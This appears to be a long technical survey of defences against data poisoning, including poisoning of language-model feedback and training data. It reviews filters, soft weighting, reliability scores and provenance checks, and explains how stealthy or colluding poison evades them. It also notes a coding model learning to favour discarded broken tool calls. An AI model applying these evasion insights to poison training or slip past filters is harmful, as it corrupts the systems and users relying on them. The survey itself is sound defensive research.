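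One response is to put a probability distribution on the attacker's method as well. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) do this for evasion attacks in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They treat the attack as a random process that turns an original input into a corrupted one, and can mix several known attack methods if the defender doesn't know which to expect. The defended model then averages its prediction over the originals that could have produced the input it received. They assume clean training data, so their method protects a model's answers but not its weights.

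### Estimating the poison's distribution from the data

An operator with enough data can also try to learn what poisoned data looks like. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) does this for naive Bayes spam filters, which classify an email by how often each of its words appears in spam and in legitimate mail.

Operators of spam filters may label everything from a known spam source as spam and retrain on it. An attacker who controls one of these sources can send emails full of words from legitimate mail. The retrained filter then treats those words as evidence of spam and becomes less able to tell spam from legitimate mail.

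Miller and colleagues fit two word distributions to the emails labelled as spam, instead of the usual one. When the filter is retrained, one distribution starts from the word frequencies of the older spam, and the other from the new emails that look most legitimate. The algorithm then alternates between using Bayes' rule to find the probability that each email came from each distribution, much as in the formula above, and re-estimating both distributions with these probabilities as weights. At the end, it discards the distribution whose emails mostly resemble legitimate mail.

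Two distributions always fit the data at least as well as one, even without an attack. To decide whether the second is needed, Miller and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. In the retraining experiments, two distributions had a better BIC score than one at every attack size they tried.

The experimenters trained the filter on about 8,000 spam and 8,000 legitimate emails, then added up to 100,000 attack emails. The ordinary filter's accuracy fell rapidly beyond 20,000 attack emails, while the defended filter's stayed at around 90% throughout. These attacks are large, since even 20,000 emails is more than twice the amount of genuine spam. The test also favours the defence, because the experimenters generated the attack emails by drawing words at random from the model of legitimate mail, which is close to what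 the second distribution is set up to find. The method does not handle an attacker who poisons both kinds of mail at once.

*BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, a successor by Li, Miller and colleagues, removes this last restriction. It fits several distributions to every class, then tries removing or revising each one and moving its examples to the class that fits them best. If this lowers the total BIC, the moved examples count as poison. The defender needs no clean data and need not know which classes the attacker has poisoned. However, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker is unaware of the defence, and they look for poison that is typical of a class other than the one it is labelled with. A false rating for a plausible answer may have no such mismatch.

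### How many honest inputs a filter rejects

When poisoned inputs are rare enough, most of what even an accurate filter rejects is clean. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are poisoned, and a filter catches 95% of poisoned inputs and wrongly rejects 1% of clean ones. It rejects 95 of the 100 poisoned inputs and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about half of its rejections are clean. If only 0.1% of the inputs were poisoned, 91% of the rejections would be clean.

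This is usually tolerable for training. The model loses 1% of its honest data, and the poison falls from 1% of the total to about 0.05%. A loop as large as the one for Cursor's Tab, with at least 25 million requests per checkpoint, would lose a quarter of a million honest requests each time, but the model would still have plenty to learn from. An operator can reduce the loss by giving doubtful inputs less weight instead of rejecting them.

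The error becomes serious when the operator uses rejections for more than filtering. Suspending every account that triggers the filter would punish about as many honest users as attackers in the first example, and ten times as many in the second. The honest data that the filter rejects also comes from people whose requests or opinions are unusual, so a filter that removes 1% of all honest data may remove most of what a small group of users contributes.

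### Poison that looks like ordinary data

So far the filter has screened a single number. In regression, the model predicts a number from several features, such as the interest rate on a loan from the borrower's income and debts. If the weights have a normal posterior with covariance matrix Σ, and the noise has variance 1/β, the predictive variance for an input with features x is

σ²(x) = 1/β + xᵀΣx.

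The first term is noise and the second is uncertainty about the weights. With one feature equal to 1, the variance is 1 + 0.25, as in the running example. If the feature is 4, the variance is 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, and a 99% test accepts errors of up to 5.76. An accepted point can then move the weight by up to 1.15, twice as far as when the feature is 1. So this kind of filter accepts the largest errors on unfamiliar inputs, which also have the most influence on the weights.

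Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, use the same predictive variance in a defence called BayesClean. They first designed an attack that existing defences handle badly. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and chooses poisoned points to maximise

α × (the trained model's error) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection).

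At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage. At α = 0.1, avoiding detection matters most.

To measure the risk of detection, they make two copies of the regression line that clean data would produce, shifting one up and the other down by the typical size of an honest error. The risk is the product of the poisoned points' average squared errors from these two lines. It is lowest when the poisoned points lie on one of the shifted lines, where they are no further from the clean line than many honest points are.

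Finding the best points is hard because changing them changes the trained model. The attack therefore trains the model, works backwards through the training steps to compute how each point affected the result, adjusts the points, and repeats. It also rescales the two parts of the objective. Without rescaling, the detection term dominated in a test on artificial data, and the points jumped straight from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking ones.

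Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tried the attack on four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The poison made up as much as 45% of the training data. They tested it against three established defences:

- **TRIM** repeatedly trains the model on the points with the smallest errors and drops the rest.
- **Huber regression** keeps every point but limits the influence of those with large errors.
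- **SEVER** calculates how each point would change the model and removes the points whose effects stand out most.

The reported score for each defence is the percentage by which it reduced the model's error on new data. When the attacker mainly prioritised stealth, most defences scored below zero, so the model would have done better without them. Even when the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection, some defences helped only if poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and did harm above that. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the one on appliances. Results were much the same for small neural networks.

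TRIM fails because it assumes that poisoned points have larger errors than clean ones. As the share of poisoned points grows, they pull the regression line towards themselves, until the clean points have the larger errors and TRIM starts to discard them. In a demonstration on artificial data, TRIM rejected several clean points and none of the poisoned ones.

The experiments make the older defences look worse than they might in practice. TRIM and SEVER need to know in advance how many points to reject, and the experimenters set this at 40% because their attacks went up to 45%. When only 5% of the data is poisoned, they throw away at least seven clean points for every poisoned one. A stealthy attack also does less damage, so any defence has less to repair. Neither setting explains the poor results of Huber regression, which rejects no points.

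### How BayesClean uses predictive variance

BayesClean doesn't need an estimate of how much poison there is. It fits a Bayesian linear regression to all the data, including any poison, and estimates the noise variance along with the weights. It then calculates a prediction and predictive standard deviation for each point. It keeps points within c₁ standard deviations of their prediction and removes those beyond c₂, and the operator can inspect the points in between.

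The reasoning is that poison conflicting with the clean data increases the fitted model's errors, which raises the estimated noise. The accepted band therefore widens as the share of poison rises. This keeps BayesClean from discarding most of the clean points when the fitted line has shifted, but it also lets in more poison.

The experiments set c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1.5 and also rejected the points in between, which made the rule much stricter than a 99% test. In the running example, it would accept only ratings within 0.56 of zero and discard 62% of honest ratings. (These figures follow the rule as described in words. The printed formula compares |y| with |μ + c₁σ|, where μ is the prediction. This is presumably a mistake, because it would sometimes reject a perfectly predicted point.) A linear regression can still work after losing this much data, because the remaining points lie around the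 same line. But a language model that trained only on its least surprising interactions would probably learn very little from them.

BayesClean was also tested against Proda and DUTI. Proda trains many models on small random groups of points and keeps the best. DUTI looks for the training points that most affect the model's error on a small trusted set. BayesClean was competitive when there was little poison and the attack was aggressive. It did better than most of the other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, even if the attacker was trying to avoid detection. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though it was given their exact number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30%.

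DUTI also performed well, except on Boston house prices, where its trusted set contained only eight examples. This suggests that a modest amount of verified data can work as well as a careful model of uncertainty, if there is enough of it to represent the task.

For neural networks, BayesClean was again competitive in most cases, but all the defences did worse than on linear models and some results were negative.

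Carnerero-Cano and colleagues are considering systems such as networks of identical sensors, which an attacker can compromise all at once. In a large commercial loop, attackers could realistically supply 20% of the feedback only on an obscure subject. The result is also limited because the data did not change over time and the attacker did not adapt. An attacker who knows where a band of half a standard deviation lies can easily stay inside it.

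BayesClean also differs from the basic test because the data it screens have already shaped its predictions. In online learning, an operator can calculate the band from earlier cycles, before the new batch can widen it.

### Why unfamiliar images can look probable

A photograph contains thousands of numbers, so an operator cannot write down its prior predictive distribution by hand. A deep generative model seems a natural substitute because it learns to assign a probability density to every possible image. Many researchers expected such a model to give low density, or likelihood, to images unlike its training data.

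Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found the opposite in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, a model that converts an image into simple random noise through reversible steps, which lets it calculate the image's exact density.

The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464, and the images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers were more probable by about 3,300 bits per image. A filter that rejected improbable images would have accepted the house numbers and discarded the CIFAR-10 photographs.

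The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and several other pairs of datasets. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, as expected. Nalisnick and colleagues warned against using these densities to recognise familiar inputs until researchers understood the problem better.

Suppose the filter in the running example scores 3,072 independent ratings together, and an attacker sets every one to 0. Since 0 is the most probable value for each rating, this is the most probable combination. But honest ratings vary, and 3,072 of them would practically never all be 0. If the filter divides each rating by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, the total for honest data is about 3,072, give or take 80. The attacker's total is 0, which is suspicious because the data fit the prediction too well.

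*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) gives the general explanation in terms of entropy, a measure of how varied data are ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data). Let P be the distribution of familiar data, Q that of unfamiliar data, and p the model's density. The average log-likelihood of familiar data exceeds that of unfamiliar data by

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

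where KL is the KL divergence and H is entropy. The first term is large when the unfamiliar data do not match the model, which is what a filter relies on. But if the unfamiliar data are much less varied than the familiar data, H(Q) − H(P) is negative and can outweigh it. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that a simple image can have a high density and still occupy such a thin region that the model would almost never generate it. Its remedy is to check the size of this region as well as the likelihood.

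### What later repairs achieved

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several attempts to correct the likelihood. Complexity corrections adjust for how simple an image is. Typicality tests reject inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Likelihood ratios compare the density the model assigns to an input with the density a more general model assigns to it.

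Kim and Yoon (2026) tested such methods side by side in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Each column heading names the familiar images first.

| Method | CIFAR-10, then house numbers | CIFAR-10, then faces | Handwritten digits, then clothing |
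|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Typicality (entropy version) | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| SPEM | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Corrections that fixed the well-known failure often failed in a case where plain likelihood had worked. The exception is SPEM, Kim and Yoon's own method. It uses a separate, pretrained image network to measure how closely an image resembles stored familiar ones, adds more noise the less it resembles them, and then calculates the likelihood. The extra noise makes unfamiliar images more varied, which removes the likelihood advantage of simple images.

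However, the similarity measure alone did at least as well on these images. SPEM even worked when Kim and Yoon replaced the image with pure noise of the chosen strength. In a test with a deliberately weakened similarity measure, adding the likelihood raised the AUROC from about 0.76 to around 0.8. But most of the improvement in the table comes from the pretrained network, which represents what an image shows instead of its individual pixels.

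Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. Their generative model also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers when it worked on pixels, but it could tell the datasets apart when it worked on a pretrained network's summary of each image. Performance depended heavily on the choice of network. Across four collections of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 0.93 with one network and 0.64 with another.

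Likelihood is also more reliable for tabular data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, found that the reversal was rare in 47 tabular datasets and in ten sets of image and text summaries. They attribute this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. An operator is therefore better off applying the basic test to a short numerical summary of an input than to the raw input.

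These experiments test whether a filter notices unfamiliar data, which is easier than noticing poison because the images of house numbers were not designed to resemble images of animals.

### Text that is too fluent to reject

For text, a language model can supply the predictive distribution. The usual score is perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to each successive token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity exceeds a set threshold.

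This score can catch clumsy attacks. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poisoned text that its designers did not try to disguise, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it low quality. But an attacker with a language model can easily write fluent poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for the harmless ones. Any threshold low enough to remove most of the poison would remove even more of the harmless text.

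Other attacks produce poisoned text that is hard to separate from clean text by perplexity. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the worked reasoning some models train on. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes an attack that makes models reproduce copyrighted text, and reports that filtering out most of the poisoned data would also remove most of the clean data.

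More elaborate anomaly detectors have not done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, in which each detector flagged the most unusual 2%. Most versions found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that were flagged with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned.

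*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that treats high loss as suspicious, and its AUROC was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others. An AUROC of zero means that practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so flagging low loss instead would have separated them almost perfectly. The paper acknowledges that filtering in the opposite direction may help. But the experimenters measured the loss after the model had trained on poisoned data and learned to predict it. A filter that screens examples before the model trains on them may find no such difference.

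Perplexity is even less useful against a user who only rates answers. In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the model wrote every false answer that the attacker upvoted, so a filter built on the same model would probably not flag those answers as improbable.

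## Giving doubtful inputs less weight instead of rejecting them

In reinforcement learning, discarding an example can have the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, which is better than a penalty. This is why Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, such as broken calls to read a file or run a command, when Cursor discarded the examples that contained them. Jackson and colleagues explain that these calls could never earn a negative reward, even on a task the model was likely to fail.

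Suppose, to simplify, that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a task with probability p. An honest attempt then earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A broken call that is discarded earns 0, so training favours broken calls on every task the model would fail more than half the time. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. In the simplified version, a broken call then earns −1, so an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

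Keeping the broken calls at reduced weight would have only partly fixed the problem. At half weight, a broken call scores −0.5, and training still favours it when p is below 0.25. At a tenth of full weight, the cut-off is 0.45. An operator should therefore give full weight to failures the model can cause by itself, and reduce the weight only of doubtful inputs from users.

A rating depends on both the user and the answer. If a filter discards every surprising rating, the model can't learn from its worst answers or its unexpected successes. Giving those ratings less weight lets the model still learn something from them.

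### Bayes' rule with a weight on each observation

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the likelihood p(y | θ), the probability of the observation for each possible value of θ. Generalised Bayesian updating allows other measures of how well each θ accounts for the observation. One option is to multiply the logarithm of the likelihood by a weight w² between 0 and 1, which gives

q(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ)^(w²) × p(θ).

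A weight of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a weight of 0 rejects the observation, leaving the prior unchanged. If the noise is normal, a weight w between 0 and 1 has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by w². A rating with a weight of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1 therefore counts as much as a fully trusted rating with a noise variance of 10.

*Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate weight for each observation from the gap between the observation and its prediction, whereas most earlier work gave every observation the same weight. The method, called the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF), adds one line to a Kalman filter.

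In the algorithm, μ is the current estimate and Σ its variance. F describes how the hidden quantity moves between observations, and Q is the variance of any random movement. H describes how an observation depends on the hidden quantity, and R is the noise variance. In the running example, F, H and R are 1 and Q is 0. Suppose a rating of 6 arrives when the belief is N(0, 0.25):

1. **Move the estimate forward.** μ ← Fμ, which leaves it at 0.
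2. **Add the uncertainty from any movement.** Σ ← FΣFᵀ + Q, which leaves it at 0.25.
3. **Predict the observation.** ŷ = Hμ = 0.
4. **Calculate the weight from the gap.** Here w² = 1/(1 + 6²/4) = 0.1.
5. **Add the weighted evidence to the precision, the inverse of the variance.** Σ⁻¹ ← Σ⁻¹ + w²HᵀR⁻¹H = 4 + 0.1 = 4.1.
6. **Calculate the gain.** K = w²ΣHᵀR⁻¹ = 0.1/4.1, or about 0.024.
7. **Update the estimate.** μ ← μ + K(y − ŷ), which gives 0.15.

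The fourth line is the addition to the ordinary Kalman filter. If w is always 1, the remaining lines are the ordinary filter, which would move the estimate to 1.2. The weight also affects the variance, which measures the filter's uncertainty. An ordinary update would reduce the variance to 0.2, but this one reduces it only to 0.244 because it gives the rating of 6 very little weight.

### Soft and hard weights

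Duran-Martin and colleagues consider soft weights, which fall gradually as the gap grows, and a hard weight, which drops from 1 to 0 at a threshold. The soft weight in the example is the inverse multi-quadratic,

w² = 1/(1 + r²/c²),

where r is the gap and c is the gap at which the weight falls to one half. The example uses c = 2. A variant measures the gap relative to the noise, which makes no difference here because the noise variance is 1. The hard weight can reproduce the 99% test if the operator sets its threshold at a gap of 2.88.

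With the soft weight, a rating of y moves the estimate by

y/(5 + y²).

The table compares this with the other methods. It also includes clipping, which treats any gap above 2.88 as if it were exactly 2.88.

| Rating | No filter | Clipping | Hard weight | Soft weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 2.87 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
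| 6 | 1.20 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.02 |

Under the soft weight, the most damaging rating is √5, or about 2.24, which moves the estimate by 0.22. Larger ratings move it less. Under the hard weight, a single rating can move the estimate by up to 0.58, more than twice as much. But the soft weight also slightly reduces the effect of ordinary ratings, so a rating of 1 moves the estimate by 0.17 instead of 0.20.

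Duran-Martin and colleagues also derive the formula for the soft weight from a more conventional Bayesian model, in which each rating has its own unknown noise level and the filter has a prior for it. A rating far from its prediction is then evidence that this particular rating is noisy. For a suitable prior, the most probable noise level gives exactly the soft weight above. The derivation ignores the filter's uncertainty about its own estimate, so a given prediction error gets the same weight no matter how many ratings the filter has seen.

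For a new product, the prior variance might be 4 instead of 0.25. A typical honest rating would then be about 2.24 from its prediction and would get a weight of only 0.44, so the filter would learn slowly when its estimate was most uncertain. But any one rating could move the estimate by at most 1.8, compared with 4.6 under the 99% test.

### How much one observation can change the posterior

A false observation can change the filter's uncertainty as well as its estimate, and the posterior influence function measures both changes. It is the KL divergence between the posterior computed with the genuine observation and the posterior computed with a false one in its place. If this divergence stays below some finite limit for every possible false value, the posterior is outlier-robust.

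Suppose an attacker replaces a rating of 0 with a rating of y. Under the ordinary update, the posterior influence is 0.1y², which has no upper limit. It is 3.6 for a rating of 6 and 250 for a rating of 50. The soft weight keeps the influence to at most about 0.13, while the hard weight lets it peak at 0.83, just inside the threshold. Duran-Martin and colleagues found the same pattern when they tracked an object moving in two dimensions, with the hard weight having a higher peak near its cut-off than the soft one.

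They prove that the ordinary Kalman filter is never outlier-robust, and that WoLF is outlier-robust if its weighting function meets two conditions:

- The weight itself has an upper limit.
- The weight multiplied by the size of the observation, w²|y|, also has an upper limit.

The second condition requires the weight to fall at least as fast as the observation grows. Both the soft and hard weights satisfy it. The proof also covers the extended Kalman filter, which approximates a nonlinear model with a linear one at each step.

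The theorem covers one false observation, taking everything before it as given. It does not limit what an attacker can achieve with many small steps in one direction. The limit it does give may also be large, so an operator still has to calculate it, as in the example.

### Training small neural networks on corrupted data

An extended Kalman filter can train a neural network by treating the network's weights as the hidden quantity to estimate. Each training example is then an observation, and the filter uses the gap between the network's output and the correct answer to update the weights.

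Duran-Martin and colleagues tested this on nine standard regression datasets, with networks of 141 to 401 weights. They used a tenth of each dataset to scale the rest, then gave each correct answer in the remaining data a 10% chance of being replaced by a random number between −50 and 50. On the Kin8nm dataset, the ordinary extended Kalman filter had about three times the typical prediction error of WoLF with soft weights. Online gradient descent was 40% faster than WoLF but had twice the error. Two older robust filters were about as accurate as WoLF, but they took 6 and 12 times as long because they repeat their calculations several times for each example.

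The experimenters also varied the corruption rate from 0 to 45% without retuning WoLF. As the rate rose, WoLF's error grew more slowly than that of the two unprotected methods, and at about the same pace as that of the older robust filters.

These results provide little evidence about how the method would handle a deliberate attack. After scaling, most genuine answers should have been roughly between 0 and 1, so nearly all the false ones were obvious. The experimenters also chose the value of c that gave the lowest error in a first trial with the same kind of corruption. An operator would have to choose c before knowing what the attacker will do.

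In one version of the object-tracking experiment, the hard weight also wrongly rejected about 7% of observations. Each time this happened, the filter didn't update its estimate, which led to occasional large errors. In a separate experiment where the inputs arrived from smallest to largest, every method did worst at the beginning, when there was too little data to tell a false answer from a true one.

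### When the surprise is genuine

Like the 99% test, soft weights slow the filter's response to a real change in users' preferences. If a redesign raises the average preference moderately, from 0 to 2, the first rating afterwards moves the estimate by an average of 0.40 under the ordinary update, 0.27 with the hard weight and 0.19 with the soft weight.

The soft weight handles a large change much better than the hard weight does. Suppose every rating after the redesign is 6. The ordinary update brings the estimate to within 1 of the new value after 20 ratings, while the soft weight takes about 50. The hard weight rejects every rating, so the estimate stays at 0.

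*A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (2025) points out that WoLF's lower weights also stop it from converging quickly after an unexpected change in the hidden quantity. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) argues more broadly that generalised Bayesian methods can ignore occasional outliers, but if the model is systematically wrong, they may treat all the data as outliers and ignore them all. Duran-Martin and colleagues themselves list sudden jumps in the hidden quantity among the problems WoLF does not solve. WoLF also needs the noise variance in advance.

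One response is to let the model switch between several patterns, or regimes, and open a new one when the data no longer fit. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single extreme observation can then make the model open a new regime, even if WoLF protects the estimate within each regime. A new regime starts with a vague prior, which gives the extreme value a higher probability than the established regimes do. The odds of a new regime rise as the value becomes more extreme, so the observation's influence on the posterior again has no upper limit.

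The method waits for a batch of observations before deciding whether to change regime, so that one outlier cannot trigger a change by itself. A larger batch gives more protection but makes the model slower to detect a real change. On financial order data, electricity demand and a synthetic system, the method reduced forecasting error by up to 67% compared with other online Bayesian methods. An operator who gives each new topic or group of users its own estimate faces the same tradeoff. If one odd message is enough to create a new group, an attacker can create one whose estimate is based on almost no honest data.

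### Judging an example by its effect on the model

WoLF reduces an observation's weight because it is surprising. *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (2021) instead asks how much an example would change the model's behaviour. The usual tool for this is an influence function, which estimates how the loss on a chosen set of data would change if training gave one example slightly more weight:

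influence = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and ∇L(V) is the gradient on the chosen data. H is now the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the weights. A large positive value means that training on the example would probably make the model worse on the chosen data.

The defence first applies a conventional filter, which removes points too far from the centre of their class along the line between the two class centres. It then calculates the influence of each remaining point and compares it with the average influence of recent points. If a point's influence is too high, the defence alters the point to reduce its influence, rather than giving it a lower weight.

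An influence function can catch examples that a prediction gap misses because it takes the features into account directly. An example with an unremarkable gap may still have a large effect if its features are unusual. In a regression with one weight, for instance, WoLF's soft weight allows a maximum shift of 0.22 when the feature is 1 but 0.45 when it is 4.

However, comparing each point's influence with a recent average means the defence keeps altering data even if every user is honest, because some points will always be above average. Altering points is also easier with numerical features than with text, where a small change to a sentence may turn it into something no user would write.

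### The cost for a model with billions of weights

WoLF takes no longer than an ordinary Kalman filter, but both are too slow for a large model. The filter stores a covariance matrix with a row and a column for each weight, and according to Duran-Martin and colleagues, each update takes on the order of m³ operations for m weights. With 401 weights, that is about 64 million operations, which a laptop can easily do. A model with 7 billion weights, like the one Hillel and colleagues attacked, would need a matrix with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill nearly 100 million terabytes at two bytes each. The Hessian in the influence-function defence has as many entries.

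Simpler versions of the filter need less computation. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) calculates the gain in advance and keeps it fixed, so the computation per step grows with the square of the number of unknowns rather than the cube. That is still far too much for a language model. A low-rank approximation saves more by keeping only a few directions of uncertainty, so its storage grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) uses one for a network's hidden layers and keeps a full covariance matrix only for the final layer. Its method updates every weight online and balances speed and accuracy competitively, but it was tested on decision-making problems rather than poisoning attacks.

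The training system could also use the weight without the rest of the filter, by multiplying each example's gradient by w² before adding it to the batch. This takes less computation than the full filter and adds almost none to training. In a regression with the soft weight from the running example, each example would pull on the prediction with strength 4r/(4 + r²), which peaks at a gap of 2 and then declines. But the theorem does not apply, because it limits influence on a posterior and this method has none.

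Language models raise a further difficulty because they predict tokens, not numbers. Duran-Martin and colleagues show how to extend WoLF to classification, which is closer to predicting a token, but leave the choice of weighting function for such data to future work. Reducing the weight of text to which the model assigns low probability, the obvious choice, would give poisoned answers more weight than honest data when the poisoned answers have lower perplexity, as they did in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*.

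For now, the method is most practical for small numerical summaries, such as the average rating for each type of request. A million separate estimates like the one in the running example would require storing only two million numbers, a mean and a variance for each.

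## Judging ratings and the users who give them

The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* would get past a filter that reads only prompts and answers, because only the thumbs-up ratings are dishonest. To catch it, an operator has to estimate how much to trust a rating, which depends on who gave it. An operator can learn little about a user from a single rating, but more from an account's record of hundreds.

### A reliability score for each user

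Let ρ be the probability that a user's rating is correct. The operator doesn't know ρ, but can learn about it whenever the user rates an answer whose quality the operator has verified, such as a program that passes or fails its tests. A convenient prior for ρ is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to

ρ^(a−1) (1 − ρ)^(b−1)

and whose mean is a/(a + b). Each rating that agrees with a verified answer adds 1 to a, and each one that disagrees adds 1 to b.

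Suppose every new account starts at Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 0.9. After 20 honest ratings, the posterior is Beta(29, 1) and the mean is 0.97. If the user then gives five dishonest ratings and the operator catches all of them, the posterior is Beta(29, 6), which still has a mean of 0.83.

An attacker can therefore build trust first and exploit it later. If the operator ignores accounts with a mean below 0.8, two caught lies exclude a new account, but the operator can still count this one's ratings after six. Only lies the operator catches lower the mean, and if it verifies a random 5% of ratings, it misses all five lies 77% of the time.

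The score affects training through Bayes' rule. Let q be the probability, based on earlier data, that an answer is good. After a thumbs-up from a user with mean reliability ρ, it becomes

P(good | thumbs-up) = ρq / [ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − q)].

If earlier data gives an answer only a 5% chance of being good, one thumbs-up from the account with 20 honest ratings raises that chance to 60%. After the account's five lies, its thumbs-up would raise the chance from 5% to only 20%. A thumbs-up from a new account would raise it to 32%, so the attacker does better to abandon the old account and open another.

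One remedy for saved-up trust is to gradually forget old ratings. Suppose the operator multiplies a and b by 0.9 before adding each new rating. Twenty honest ratings then bring the mean to 0.99, and five subsequent lies reduce it to 0.58. But forgetting also helps the attacker, whose account needs only 14 more honest ratings to return to 0.9, compared with 25 if the operator never forgets.

### Estimating the truth and the raters together

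Verified answers are scarce. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reliability without any, for cases where several people judge the same items. Their example was doctors assessing the same patients. The method treats both the correct labels and the raters' error rates as unknown, and estimates them in turn:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each label.
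2. Compare each rater with these labels to estimate how often the rater gives each answer when each label is correct.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three people rate an answer that is equally likely to be good or bad. The first, who is right 90% of the time, approves of it. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, disapprove. The first rating raises the odds that the answer is good to 9 to 1, and each of the others divides those odds by 1.5, leaving 4 to 1, so the accurate rater outweighs the other two. A user who approves of everything has no effect on the odds, because their approval is equally likely whether the answer is good or bad.

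The method fails if colluding accounts form a majority. Suppose five accounts rate the same 100 answers. Two are honest and right 90% of the time, and the other three always give the opposite of the truth. The majority vote is then wrong on every answer. The colluders appear perfect when measured against that vote, and the honest raters appear to be right only 10% of the time. The algorithm then counts the honest votes as evidence for the opposite label.

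The algorithm cannot detect this mistake from the ratings alone. If good and bad answers are equally common, reversing every label and changing each rater's accuracy from p to 1 − p leaves the probability of the observed ratings unchanged. The algorithm can choose between the two explanations only by assuming that most raters are honest. A few answers from a trusted set would show which explanation is right here, but they might not be enough if the colluders rate 95 answers honestly and lie about the other five. The algorithm would then estimate the colluders' accuracy at 100% and the honest raters' at about 86%, and it would get all five labels wrong. The operator would notice only if the trusted set happened to include one of the five.

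Colluders don't always need a majority. The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so six accounts that are each right 60% of the time outweigh one that is right 90% of the time. If one person controls all six, their agreement should count for no more than a single vote.

A more basic difficulty for a deployed chatbot is that most answers have only one rater, the user who asked for them. To use this method, an operator would have to show the same answers to several people or pool ratings of similar answers. The method determines the label and weight that each rating has in the update but, like the Beta score, does not change the model's parameters by itself.

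### Judging data by where it came from

If several accounts may belong to one attacker, it makes sense to judge their data together. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) does this using provenance, a record of where each example came from, such as the device, its software version or the user's account. The method groups the examples by one of these features. For each group in turn, it trains one model with the group's data and one without. If the model without the group is more accurate on a trusted set, the operator discards the whole group.

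Testing examples in groups by source extends the older method of testing one example at a time, which Baracaldo and colleagues call Reject on Negative Impact. A single poisoned example may have too small an effect to measure, but the combined effect of a hundred from the same source may be large enough. Testing groups also takes far less computation, because the number of training runs depends on the number of groups rather than the number of examples.

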